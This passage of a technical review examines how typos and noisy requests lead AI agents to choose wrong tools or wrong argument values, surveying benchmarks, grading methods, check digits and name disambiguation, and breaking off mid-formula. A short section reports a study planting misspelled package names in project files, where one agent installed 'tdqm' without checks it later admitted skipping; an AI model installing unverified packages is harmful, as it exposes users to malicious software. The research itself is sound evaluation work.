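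An agent can't earn credit on the typo benchmark for leaving an unusual name as typed. The reference calls come from the clean requests, so when a typo has altered a name, only the original spelling counts as correct. An agent that changed every Jhon to John would do well on this benchmark but would misspell some real people's names in use. A fairer test would include requests where the unusual spelling is correct and count how often the agent keeps it.

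File names raise the same problem. In an example from Salesforce, a user asks by voice to move a file called `final_report.pdf`, but the speech recogniser writes "final report.pdf", with a space. The agent passes that name to the tool, which returns an error because no such file exists. The right name here is the one in the directory, but if the user had asked the agent to create a new file, they might have wanted the space.

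Some arguments also have several acceptable values. If a user asks the agent to text someone "runing late", the agent could reasonably send the message as typed or correct the spelling. A grader that accepts only one version will mark the other wrong.

### How a reasonable question can score zero

An agent unsure about "Jonh" could ask the user how to spell the name. Many single-call tests give no credit for asking. In the program Zhou and colleagues use, a reply without a call produces an empty list, which counts as an omitted tool call, so the agent gets the same score as one that booked an appointment for the wrong person.

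In the text version of BFCL, the agent's turn ends as soon as it writes anything other than a tool call. Salesforce changed this for spoken requests, arguing that penalising an agent for checking a doubtful spelling "would encourage reckless tool calls". In the audio version, a language model judges whether the agent's message asks about spelling, format or an exact value. If it does, a simulated user answers from a list prepared for that request.

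For example, one speech recogniser turned "Liam Neeson" into "Liam Neeeson". The list for that request contains the correct name, so an agent that asks how to spell it receives "Liam Neeson" and can then make the call. The grader marks only the calls, not the exchange. The agent gets no answer to questions about preferences, next steps or values that aren't on the list.

This removes the penalty for sensible questions, but also for unnecessary ones. An agent that confirms every name and number loses no marks, although a caller who has already spelled out N-E-E-S-O-N might hang up. The list also limits what the test can measure, because an agent gets no reply when it asks about a real ambiguity that the benchmark's makers didn't anticipate.

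### Testing the remedies on an account number

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest handling cases like Miami by replacing exact matching with semantic similarity, a score for how close two values are in meaning. They leave the testing to future work. An obvious test is a value where a near match is useless, such as when an agent should pay account 4417059238 but writes 4417059288.

A simple measure of spelling similarity shows the problem:

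similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed / length of the longer text).

The account numbers differ in one digit out of ten, so their similarity is 0.90. "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida" have a similarity of only 0.64, ignoring capitalization, because the change adds five letters and the longer text has 14 characters. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct location therefore also accepts the wrong account number.

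Semantic similarity usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings should handle "FL" and "Florida" better than a count of letters does. But an account number has no meaning beyond its exact digits, and two account numbers that share nine digits will probably still score as close. Salesforce gives a similar example, in which a speech recogniser gets one digit of an employer's tax number wrong and the call fails, even though the transcript looks largely correct to a human reader.

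A model judge could treat places and account numbers differently, but this depends largely on its instructions. The judge in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) accepts arguments that are "functionally the same" as the reference, such as a reworded key phrase. A careful judge would reject a wrong account number under that rule. However, when a task needs several calls to the same tool, the judge is told to check only that each expected call has a match, so extra calls would not lower the score. That is reasonable for an extra employee search, but not for an extra payment to a stranger.

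*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses a judge that compares answers rather than tool calls. The judge accepts standard aliases and clear abbreviations, so "Miami, FL" should pass. Specific entities, numbers and dates must match "accurately enough to be considered correct in context". A strict reading of that phrase would exclude the wrong account number, but it leaves the judge some discretion.

The most lenient instructions are in *Reinforced Agent* (2026), which tells a judge for BFCL tasks "Don't be pedantic" and asks it to work from the conversation and the tool's documentation. The judge could notice that the agent miscopied the digit by checking the user's message, but if the user mistyped it, the call matches everything the judge has, and the payment passes. The prompt also accepts sensible defaults where the user gave no value. That is reasonable for an optional temperature unit, but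 it might also lead the judge to accept a city the agent guessed.

Even with good instructions, a judge may miss a one-character difference between two calls. Before relying on a judge, a benchmark's makers could test it on pairs of calls that differ by one digit and count how often it misses the difference.

State checks handle the account number best. If the agent sends money to the wrong account, the final database differs from the expected one and the agent fails, however similar the two numbers look. When the task creates a record, though, a state check has the same problem as exact matching, because it compares the stored name with the expected one. An agent that saves "Jhon" in an address book fails if the test's author expected "John".

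If the user types a wrong digit in a number and the agent has no way to find the right one, no grading method can make the test fair. The agent fails if it copies the number, and it also fails if it stops to ask and nobody is there to answer. A fair test needs a solvable perturbation, which leaves at least one way to reach the correct outcome, such as a list of saved payees or a simulated user who can confirm the number.

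Matching rules could also vary by argument, with exact matches required for account numbers and near matches allowed for place names. API-Bank's rules already vary by data type, but type doesn't reliably show which arguments need an exact match. Software often stores account numbers as text, just like city names, and the genetic variant rs6034464 can't be stored as a number. The test writer would have to mark which arguments allow a near match.

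## Does noise lead to the wrong tool, or to wrong values in the right tool?

When an agent has a few clearly different tools, noise in the request mostly leads to wrong values. Choosing the wrong tool becomes a bigger risk when the agent has many tools, or several that do similar things. The evidence is indirect, because studies of noisy requests often report a single accuracy score for the whole call or examine only one of the two failures.

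The error rubric in the typo benchmark by Zhou and colleagues puts a wrong tool name and a wrong value in the same category. The rubric mentions models that "echoed a corrupted argument", but the paper gives no count of these cases. The team has released the models' answers, so anyone could make that count.

### Why the tool is usually easier to get right

Choosing a tool can take much less information than filling in a value. Picking one of eight equally likely tools takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or three yes-or-no answers, while a ten-digit account number takes log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. A request also tends to contain several clues to the right tool. In "Waht's teh wether in Columbia, MO?", "wether", the place name and the form of the question all suggest a weather lookup. An account number usually appears only once, and no other word in the sentence shows what its seventh digit should be.

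A typo therefore sends the agent to the wrong tool only if it changes the apparent gist of the request. If two tools are similar enough, a one-letter typo can be enough to change it. Suppose a bank's agent can either lock a card temporarily or block it permanently. If a customer types "block my card" instead of "lock my card", the agent will probably block it permanently, even though the typo is in an ordinary word and every value is intact.

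*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), a study of how models choose tools, sorts their mistakes into three types. A model may invent a plausible name that no tool has, pick a tool similar to the right one (sending a text message instead of an e-mail), or pick an unrelated one (creating a user account when asked to delete one). Noise in a request could contribute to any of these mistakes, but so could unclear tools.

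A bug report to LlamaIndex, issue 16757, shows how hard it can be to tell the two causes apart. Zhou and colleagues report that an agent asked to "summarise the document" called `vector_doc`, a search tool, when it should have called `list_doc`. A search tool typically returns only the passages closest to the query, so a summary based on them could miss most of the document. The request contains no typos, but "document" fits both tool names and "summarise" fits neither. The fix was to edit the tools' descriptions, which is consistent with the warning to developers in LlamaIndex's own documentation, *Tools*, that a model's choice of tool depends strongly on names and descriptions.

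Zhou and colleagues cite the report as their real-world reason for testing reworded requests, but it is better evidence of problems with unclear tools than of problems with rewording. They also cite a database project in which models chose the wrong tool from nine related ones because the descriptions were vague. The remedy was to add notes on when not to use each tool.

### Five ways to fill in an argument wrongly

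The most detailed study of wrong values is *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, by Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025). They read records of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, handling users' requests. Three annotators sorted the errors and refined the categories until they agreed almost perfectly. The five resulting categories are all failures in the arguments.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
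|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The call leaves out something the task needs | Asked to guess the gender of "Alex from the United States", the agent sends the name without the country |
| Redundant information | The call adds something the user didn't mention | Asked about jobs in the tech industry, the agent limits the search to the United States |
| Hallucinated name | The call uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have | Asked for page 5 of a message board, the agent fills in `page_size`, which doesn't exist |
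| Task deviation | The value departs from what the user asked for | The user asks about Australia, and the agent sets the region to "US" |
| Specification mismatch | The value has the wrong type, range or format | Asked for worldwide searches related to Bitcoin, the agent sets the region to "world", which the tool rejects |

A hallucinated name or a value in the wrong format usually produces an error message, but a call with a task deviation often runs normally, as in the "Columbia, MD" request.

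The categories overlap. In the job search, the user had also mentioned experience as a project manager, which the agent left out of the call. Xiong and colleagues found more than one kind of failure in over half of the failed runs. A wrong argument can also lead the agent to choose the wrong tool later. When the message board tool rejected `page_size`, the agent tried two other tools, one that lists the boards and one that shows a board's catalogue, and then gave up.

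### What happens when a value disappears from the request

For their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues took requests from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks, and added some written by GPT-4. They left out requests that couldn't be solved or whose tools needed no arguments. For each of four models, they collected 600 reference runs, then repeated them with 15 different changes. Six changes affected the tools' documentation, five their output, and four the user's request. A run failed if its arguments differed from those in the reference run.

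The four changes to the request included no typos. Two deleted the first or the last value. The third replaced the values with roundabout descriptions, so a user might ask about "the city that is home to the University of Missouri" instead of Columbia. The fourth added distracting information similar to the real values, such as a remark that the user's sister lives in Columbus, Ohio.

The table shows the percentage of runs with a task deviation. The last column is the average for two changes that only restyled the labels in a tool's output, for example from `user_name` to `userName`.

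| Model | First value deleted | Last value deleted | Roundabout description | Distracting information | Restyled tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.2 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 17.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.3 | 50.5 | 28.2 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 41.7 | 44.3 | 17.0 | 11.7 | 7.9 |

These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current agents fail, but the comparison between the columns is more useful.

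The results include no rerun with everything left unchanged, so the last column, for restyled labels, serves as the baseline. Restyling a label should make almost no difference, but GPT-3.5-Turbo departed from its reference in about 19% of those runs. Much of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, including different arguments that would have worked just as well. Compared with that baseline, distracting information added less than 4 percentage points for any model, and nothing for GPT-4o mini. Roundabout descriptions added 8 to 16 points, and deleting a value added about 31 to 54.

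When a value was missing, the models mostly wrote something else in its place. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, "missing information" failures rose only from about 7% with restyled output to between 8% and 10% with a deleted value, and they should have risen sharply if the model had left the field empty. The replacements were rarely close to the original values. Xiong and colleagues compared the two using Rouge-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, and only 4% to 11% of the wrong values after a deletion scored above 0.8 out of 1.

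The high failure rates after a deletion are partly due to the scoring, because the reference still contains the deleted value. An agent can match it only if the value is available elsewhere. For example, deleting the code "ja" from a request that mentioned the "Japanese language (ja)" did no harm because the request still named the language. In other cases, the agent called a lookup tool to find the missing information.

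A typo that makes a name unreadable should harm the arguments about as much as deleting the name would, and typos in ordinary words should do much less harm. The experiment is consistent with this, but it didn't test misspellings.

Changes to the request had little effect on the other kinds of failure. Hallucinated parameter names stayed below 2% for every model. Values in the wrong format appeared in at most 6% of runs when the request changed, but in 20% to 24% when the documentation gave the wrong data type. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report that describes the same problem in a tool for searching logs. The tool's documentation listed "1h ago" as a default time, so agents sent that value, but the program accepted only forms such as "-1h". A developer who sees many badly formatted arguments should probably check the documentation before attributing them to users' typos.

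### Similar tools with clean requests

The second half of the IBM study tested how agents choose tools. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original wording of the same 200 requests but gave the agents more tools to choose from. One language model wrote related requests, and another wrote definitions of tools that could answer them. For a question about the most points a player has scored in one basketball game, for example, the new tools included one for the most points in a career. The researchers removed new tools that were too similar to the originals, since those could have been equally correct. The average toolkit grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6.

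The table shows accuracy with each toolkit, then breaks down the errors that the researchers attribute to the larger toolkit. "Other" covers invalid syntax and the wrong number of calls, typically two instead of one.

| Model | Original toolkit (%) | Larger toolkit (%) | Wrong tool (% of errors) | Wrong value (% of errors) | Other (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5 | 96.5 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
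| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 88.5 | 27 | 43 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 89.0 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 92.5 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 90.5 | 23 | 31 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 87.0 | 42 | 32 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5 | 87.0 | 44 | 56 | 0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 87.0 | 50 | 23 | 27 |

Every model lost accuracy with the more crowded toolkit, by an average of 3.7 points. That is much less than the 13.9 points they lost when requests were reworded, though strict scoring probably explains most of that larger loss. (The Haiku row is doubtful here too, since its printed loss of 2% doesn't match its accuracies.) The requests contained no added noise, so the experiment doesn't show how typos affect the choice of tool.

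On average, the wrong tool accounted for 38% of the errors and wrong values for 46%. These shares are rough because there were few errors. Qwen2.5 72B made only seven wrong calls with the larger toolkit, so its shares of 29% and 71% must represent two and five calls. It had already made five wrong calls with the original toolkit. Unless the extra tools fixed all five, the breakdown includes some errors that the larger toolkit didn't cause.

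One error shows how the choice of tool and the values depend on each other. A user asked where Manchester United stood in the Premier League. The expected call passes the team and the league to a tool for team rankings, but one agent called a tool that returns the whole league table. That tool apparently had no parameter for the team's name, so the call also lost that value. The user could still have found the answer in the table, so the mistake was fairly harmless.

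Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on their own models, also without typos. For the request about a genetic variant, they added tools that annotate a mutation or predict its effect alongside the one that finds its type. Adding such similar tools lowered accuracy by about 8.5 points on average, slightly more than the 7.7 points lost to typos. Most of their models are smaller than IBM's, which may explain why they lost more accuracy than IBM's did.

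Real toolkits can be far larger. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor give the example of an agent that fixes software problems on GitHub and has access to about 1,200 tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a paper on search systems, uses an example with 58 tools. It cites guidance from Anthropic that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using incorrect parameters, especially when tools have similar names.

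When a toolkit is large, developers often use a search program to pick the tools most relevant to the request, and show the agent only those. The tools on this shorter list tend to be similar to each other. A misspelled request could also make the search miss the right tool, so the agent would never see it. The IBM experiment couldn't detect this because the right tool was always available.

### When the misspelling is in the tool's name

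The earlier *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added noise to the tools and left its 105 requests clean. It altered the names of tools and parameters in increasingly severe ways, starting with misspellings, then using reversed names and random strings, and finally shuffling names among the tools. The descriptions still showed what each tool did. In the hardest condition, which altered both tool and parameter names, the models' success at choosing the right tool fell by about 20 points on average, while people's fell by less than 3.

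The scoring in this benchmark keeps the two failures apart. A model earns credit for its parameters only if it has chosen the right tool, and for its values only if the parameters are also right. The share of correct calls is therefore a product:

P(correct call) = P(right tool) × P(right parameters, given the tool) × P(right values, given both).

With the original names, GPT-4 chose the right tool in 84 of 105 cases, identified the right parameters in 55 of those, and filled in the right values in 42. In the hardest condition, with altered names, the numbers were 61, 41 and 32. The share of correct calls fell from 40% to 30% overall, but among cases where GPT-4 chose the right tool, it was 50% with the original names and 52% with the altered ones. Almost the whole loss came from choosing the wrong tool, although the 61 remaining cases may have been easier than average. The same calculation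 on misspelled requests would show how much of the loss from typos comes from each kind of error.

Slightly misspelling tool names sometimes did more harm than reversing them or replacing them with random strings. GPT-3.5 chose the right tool in 75% of cases with the original names, 59% with slightly misspelled names, and 70% with reversed or random names. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct noise. If a tool is named "Get_Wether", a model may silently correct the name to "Get_Weather", which doesn't match any tool. With a random string, there is nothing to correct, so the model copies it.

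### Messy requests with many tools

An experiment has to vary both the request and the toolkit to test whether noise makes it harder to choose among many tools. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) does part of this. Its models turn a security analyst's request into a command for Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools. A command resembles a tool call because it names a program, then gives options and values. The benchmark covers 1,642 tools.

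In the three conditions, the models received the request alone, the request with a list of 20 tool names that included the right one, or the request with the list and the tools' documentation. The researchers also rewrote the requests in a "messy" style, with grammatical errors, missing verbs or prepositions, and wrong words. The first three columns of numbers are averages for clean requests across 24 model configurations. The F1 scores penalise both missing and extra items. The last column shows how much messy requests changed the total score, which is the average of the other three, in eight configurations.

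| What the model receives | Right tool (%) | Options (F1, %) | Values (F1, %) | Change with messy requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 72.0 | 45.1 | 61.1 | −3.2 |
| Request and 20 tool names | 95.2 | 48.7 | 68.2 | −1.4 |
| Request, names and documentation | 94.6 | 87.8 | 90.1 | −1.1 |

The list of names mainly helped models choose the right tool, and it cut the loss from messy requests by more than half. The documentation mainly helped with the options and values, and it reduced the loss only slightly further. This suggests that much of the loss comes from choosing the wrong tool when a model has to pick from a very large set. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the averages for messy requests combine all three scores, and a model that chooses the wrong tool usually also gets the options wrong.

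The kind of noise probably matters too, since a missing verb or a wrong word can hide what the user wants done, while a misspelled verb usually doesn't. Rewording alone changed the total score by less than a point in all three conditions, which fits the small losses Zhou and colleagues found.

Li and colleagues drew the 20 names at random, so most of them were probably poor matches for the request. A harder test would use tools that are easy to confuse. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a suitable set of 100. It includes near-duplicates such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, risky tools that delete or share files, and tools that fit the task but that the agent shouldn't call yet, such as one that updates an event before the agent knows the event's ID. Adding typos to requests for these tools, and scoring the tool and the values separately, would test the two failures together.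 In the combined test by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy was too low to show any effect of the typos.

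## What happens when the error falls on a name, a number or an identifier?

Commercial language models correct errors in ordinary words easily, in familiar names fairly well, and in numbers hardly at all. When a wrong value is also a valid one, as with "Columbia, MD", nothing in the request looks wrong.

Few studies directly measure value errors in tool calls. Zhou and colleagues told the model that wrote their typos to leave names and numbers unchanged. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) scores arguments separately from the choice of tool, but it tests requests that are indirect, vague, distracting or contradictory rather than misspelled. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as cleaning up tables, taking details over the phone and installing software.

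### Damaged words, names and numbers in one table

In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to correct a table of American hospitals. Nearly every damaged cell had an "x" in place of one of its characters, as in "hoxpital". The models received 20 rows at a time and had to return a list of corrections.

In one version of the hospital table, the researchers replaced the hospitals' names with meaningless syllables, and their phone numbers and other identifying numbers with random digits, so that a model couldn't repair an item by remembering the real hospital. They kept generic words such as "hospital" and "street". The results table shows how many damaged items of each kind four commercial models repaired.

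| Model | Ordinary words (of 14) | Invented names (of 106) | Numbers (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 14 | 78 | 6 |

Fourteen words is a small sample, but the gap between words and numbers is far too large to be chance. The models also had an advantage that an agent usually lacks, because an "x" in a phone number shows where the error is, while a 7 typed instead of a 4 does not. However, the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so some of them might do better with more reasoning.

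GPT-6.1-Sol did much better on names, apparently because it worked out how the researchers had made them. The researchers built the names from only 24 syllables, all of which appeared in every batch of rows. For 95 of the damaged names, only one combination of those syllables fitted the surviving letters, and GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of these. An agent with a contact list can similarly compare a damaged name with the names on the list.

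The models did far better with the real hospitals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 score for names, addresses and identifying numbers was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.16 in the syllable version. Some of that difference comes from the numbers, because a model may have memorized a real hospital's phone number but can't have memorized a random one. Even in the syllable version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.73 for finding the damaged cells, so it often detected errors it couldn't correct. That is a good time for an agent to look the value up or ask.

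The same study shows how much a lookup can help. Baran, an older cleaning program that isn't a language model, scored about 0.3 when it saw 20 rows at a time. With the whole table, where other rows about the same hospital contained the undamaged value, it scored 0.91 to 0.93, and invented names made no difference. (In both cases the researchers told it which cells were wrong.)

### Did "Jhon" mean John or Jon?

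Suppose a user asks an agent to e-mail "Jhon", and the company directory lists a John and a Jon. A simple program would choose the name with the smaller edit distance, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It would pick Jon, because deleting the "h" from "Jhon" takes only one edit. Getting to "John" takes two, because this measure counts a swap of two letters as two edits.

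Most people would probably guess John, since swapping two letters is a common slip. A variant called Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit. By that measure both names are one edit away, so the program has no way to choose between them.

A better method also considers who the user normally writes to and how often people make each kind of typo. Bayes' rule combines the two:

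P(name | typed text) = P(name) × P(typed text | name) / P(typed text).

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 60% of the user's messages to these two people go to John and 40% to Jon. Suppose also that the user types "Jhon" five times in a thousand when they mean John, and once in a thousand when they mean Jon. Then:

- John: 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.0030
- Jon: 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004
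- P(John | "Jhon") = 0.0030 / 0.0034 = 88%

John is the best guess, but an agent that always acted on it would send about one in eight or nine of these e-mails to the wrong person. The best guess also depends on how often the user writes to each person. If nine in ten messages went to Jon, he would be the more likely recipient given the same typo, with a probability of 64%.

The user may also have typed the name correctly, and the directory may be incomplete. Say that one message in a thousand is for a real Jhon, and that the user spells his name correctly 98% of the time. His share is 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098, about a third of John's. The chance that the user meant John drops to 68%, and the chance that they meant Jhon is 22%. Even a rare name is a serious candidate, because people type a name correctly much more often than they make any particular typo.

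Matching names by sound has different weaknesses. Soundex, an old method, keeps the first letter and turns the remaining consonants into digits, ignoring vowels and "h". John, Jon, Jhon and Jane all become J500. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses Soundex to verify callers' names. This check can accept a different name that sounds similar, yet it rejects "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters differ. In the test, 1,027 calls passed verification only because of sound-alike matching. This leniency is reasonable for a voice agent, which often can't hear how a name is spelled, but an agent choosing an e-mail recipient needs a stricter match.

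### When the correction is the mistake

Many names look like misspellings of other names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) gives the example of Danial and Daniel. *Learning Alternative Name Spellings* (2014) lists Shepard, Shepherd and Sheppard among the forms of one surname, and notes that people searching family records often don't know which form the record uses. If a user types Shepard and the agent finds no match, it should therefore try the other spellings. But if it finds both a Shepard and a Shepherd, it has no good reason to change what the user typed.

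Automatic spelling correction had this problem long before language models could call tools. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) deals with typos that produce another real word. Its corrector, which used the surrounding words to find errors in Wikipedia articles, tended to change correct but rare words, especially names. At some settings it turned "Beatty" into "Beauty" and "Riddle" into "Middle".

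A language model can also misspell a name that the user got right. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a request about "Serena Williams" for which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, put "Serrena Williams" in the tool call. The request contained no typo to copy, and the model was probably not attempting a correction, since the change made a famous name less familiar. In another case, the user asked about France in the 17th century. The tool expected the number of the century, such as 18 for the 1700s, but the model entered 16 instead of 17. Diao and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate kinds of error and say that the cases don't show how often each kind occurs.

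Errors like these can occur because a model generates a name or number piece by piece instead of copying it mechanically. Training reduces a model's average error per piece of text, but that doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce a long passage exactly (*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, 2026). Short values are much easier. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) gave a text-based agent 200 tasks that required it to collect names, e-mail addresses, codes and other exact values from a simulated user, and it recorded all of them correctly. A capable agent will probably seldom garble a short value that the user typed correctly, though a small model such as Qwen3-4B may do so more often.

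Replacing an unexpected value with a familiar one is harder to prevent. Yang and colleagues made a table of well-known films with the wrong directors, such as Stanley Kubrick instead of Pierre Morel for *Taken*, and treated the table's values as the ones to keep. When asked to clean the table without changing correct cells, the four commercial models replaced between 68% and 100% of the 57 directors with the real ones. This is understandable, since the entries were factually wrong and the prompt invited corrections.

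The researchers then told the models to trust the table over their own knowledge. GPT-6.1-Sol stopped replacing directors, but GLM-5.3 still changed 10, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12 and Qwen3.8-Max 23. An agent could make the same mistake when a user gives it a fact newer than its training, such as the name of a company's new chief executive. The tendency may depend on the kind of fact, though. In similar tests with cities, models restored the real city in at most 4% of cases for hospitals and 14% for breweries, even without the instruction to trust the table.

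### One wrong digit in an order number

A customer who wants to cancel order 10483923 but mistypes one digit could enter any of 8 × 9 = 72 other numbers, because each of the eight digits could become any of nine others. How many of these belong to real orders depends on how the shop assigns its numbers.

Suppose the shop has issued a million order numbers. If it chose them at random from the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, a typo has about a 1% chance of matching somebody else's order. The lookup will nearly always fail, so the agent can tell that something is wrong.

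If the shop instead numbers its orders consecutively from 10000000 to 10999999, changing any one of the last six digits produces another real order number. That covers 54 of the 72 possible single-digit errors. If all 72 are equally likely, a typo has a 75% chance of matching another real order, even though the shop has issued no more numbers than before. When that happens, the agent cancels the wrong order and reports success.

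A language model of any size can't detect a wrong digit in an order number from the request alone, because 10483928 is as plausible as 10483923. The agent needs something to compare the order with, such as the customer's surname, the product or the delivery address. If the customer has logged in, the shop's software can refuse to show anyone else's orders, which removes most of the danger.

### What check digits catch

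Some numbers contain a built-in test for typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of ten. For 10483923, working from right to left, the sum is

3 + 4 + 9 + 6 + 8 + 8 + 0 + 2 = 40,

so the number would pass. If the customer types 10488923, with an 8 in place of the first 3, the total is 41 and the number fails. The formula catches every error in a single digit, because no such change can alter the total by a multiple of ten. If the shop used the last digit as a Luhn check digit, all 72 of the wrong numbers would fail. The formula also catches every swap of two neighbouring digits, except 09 for 90 or the reverse.

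International bank account numbers (IBANs) have two check digits. To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, turns each letter into a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. This test catches all single-digit errors and all swaps of neighbouring digits. A random number has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

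A failed check shows that the number is wrong but not which digit to change. In an eight-digit Luhn number with one wrong digit, each position has exactly one replacement digit that would make the number valid, so there are eight possible repairs and only one is the number the customer meant. An agent that silently changed a digit until the number passed would usually produce the wrong number. It should look up the candidates or ask the customer to read the number again.

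Developers can verify the check digit in ordinary code before the tool does anything, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. If the check fails, the error message gives the agent a reason to ask the user about the number. The check won't catch a valid number that belongs to someone else, such as when a user copies the wrong line from a list of payees. Many identifiers, including many order numbers and booking references, have no check digit.

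### Misspelled values in older dialogue systems

The closest early test is *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). It studied slot filling, in which a program finds the values in a request and labels them, for example as a restaurant's name or a time. This resembles filling in a tool's arguments. ChatGPT's F1 score fell from 71.4 on clean sentences to 40.7 on sentences with typos, many of which were non-standard abbreviations. Speech recognition errors and paraphrases lowered it less, to 60.0 and 55.6.

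Dong and colleagues explain that typos can damage the value, making it hard to tell what kind of thing it is. The score of a system trained to withstand noise also fell, from 96.4 to 68.3. Adding worked examples drawn from artificially corrupted sentences to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score on typos to 65.0.

The numbers are a weak guide to current agents because the model is old and each condition contained only 30 sentences. Slot filling is also easier than a tool call in one respect, because a program only has to label "Jhon" as a person's name, while an agent still has to work out which person it is.

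### Misspelled package names

Coding agents face a similar problem when they install packages, the ready-made software a project depends on. A package manager looks up each package by its exact name, so a misspelled name can match a different package. People made this mistake well before agents did. *SpellBound* (2020) describes projects that used "loadsh" instead of the popular "lodash", and three of their maintainers confirmed they had meant "lodash".

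In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to set up projects whose files contained wrong package names. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program through which a model runs commands. The agents caught obvious misspellings such as "tranformers" in nearly every run, but some let through plausible variants such as "azurecore" for "azure-core". How often this happened depended on both the model and the harness. Agents might treat a wrong name differently if it appeared in a user's message instead of a project file.

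In one run, an agent installed "tdqm" instead of "tqdm", a common package for showing progress bars. When the researchers later asked whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped. The model evidently had the information it needed to question the name but didn't use it before installing the package. Bagmar and Saraf recommend having a program check every package name before installation.

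### Exact values over the phone

Voice agents constantly have to collect exact values and often get them wrong. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports that agents failed to record names and e-mail addresses even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. Agents can also introduce errors when they speak. *EVA-Bench* (2026) describes a voice model that read the confirmation code ZKLX8E as ZKLXIE.

Ray and Barres tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on their 200 tasks. Each agent had to get the same task right under three conditions: a normal call, a noisy one and one with many interruptions. The agents managed this for 60% of dates, 47% of phone numbers, 30% of people's names, 25% of codes, 8% of e-mail addresses and 2% of medications. They did better on phone numbers than on names, the reverse of what one might expect from the hospital table. This is probably because a caller can say only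 ten different digits, which makes each one easier to recognise than an unfamiliar name. But when an agent gets a digit wrong, the surrounding digits don't help it correct the mistake.

The agents' first version of a value was wrong in 42% to 69% of cases, depending on the system. When an agent checked a wrong value with the caller, it ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time, even though the simulated caller always spelled accurately and corrected mistakes. Some agents insisted on their first version or invented a new one.

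Most of these errors come from mishearing, so the rates don't apply to typed requests. The low repair rate still shows that an agent can notice a doubtful value and fail to fix it. With a stricter prompt that prescribed spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming each value, the share of tasks that succeeded under all three conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

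### The right tool and the wrong Alex

A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong person. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies requests such as "email Alex about the launch" when the company has more than one Alex. Its 60 tasks involve e-mail, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Five models, including versions of Claude, Amazon Nova and Llama, attempted each task with six methods. The table shows each method's results, averaged over the models.

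| Method | Wrong tool (%) | Wrong-entity action (%) | Task completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 0.0 | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Show only tools related to the request | 0.0 | 24.0 | 75.0 |
| Show only tools needed for the next step | 0.0 | 25.7 | 74.3 |
| Retrieve matching records, then act | 0.0 | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Act only if confident of the record | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Act only with recorded evidence for the choice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |

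No method chose the wrong tool, so a benchmark that scored only tool choice would have given them all full marks. Retrieving the matching records didn't help, because the agent still had to choose one of them.

The last two methods add a check before the agent acts. Each tool has a list of the things it needs to identify, such as a recipient for an e-mail. The agent collects every record that could match and gives each a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request. It goes ahead only if the best score is high enough and clearly ahead of the runner-up:

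*s*₁ > τ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > δ,

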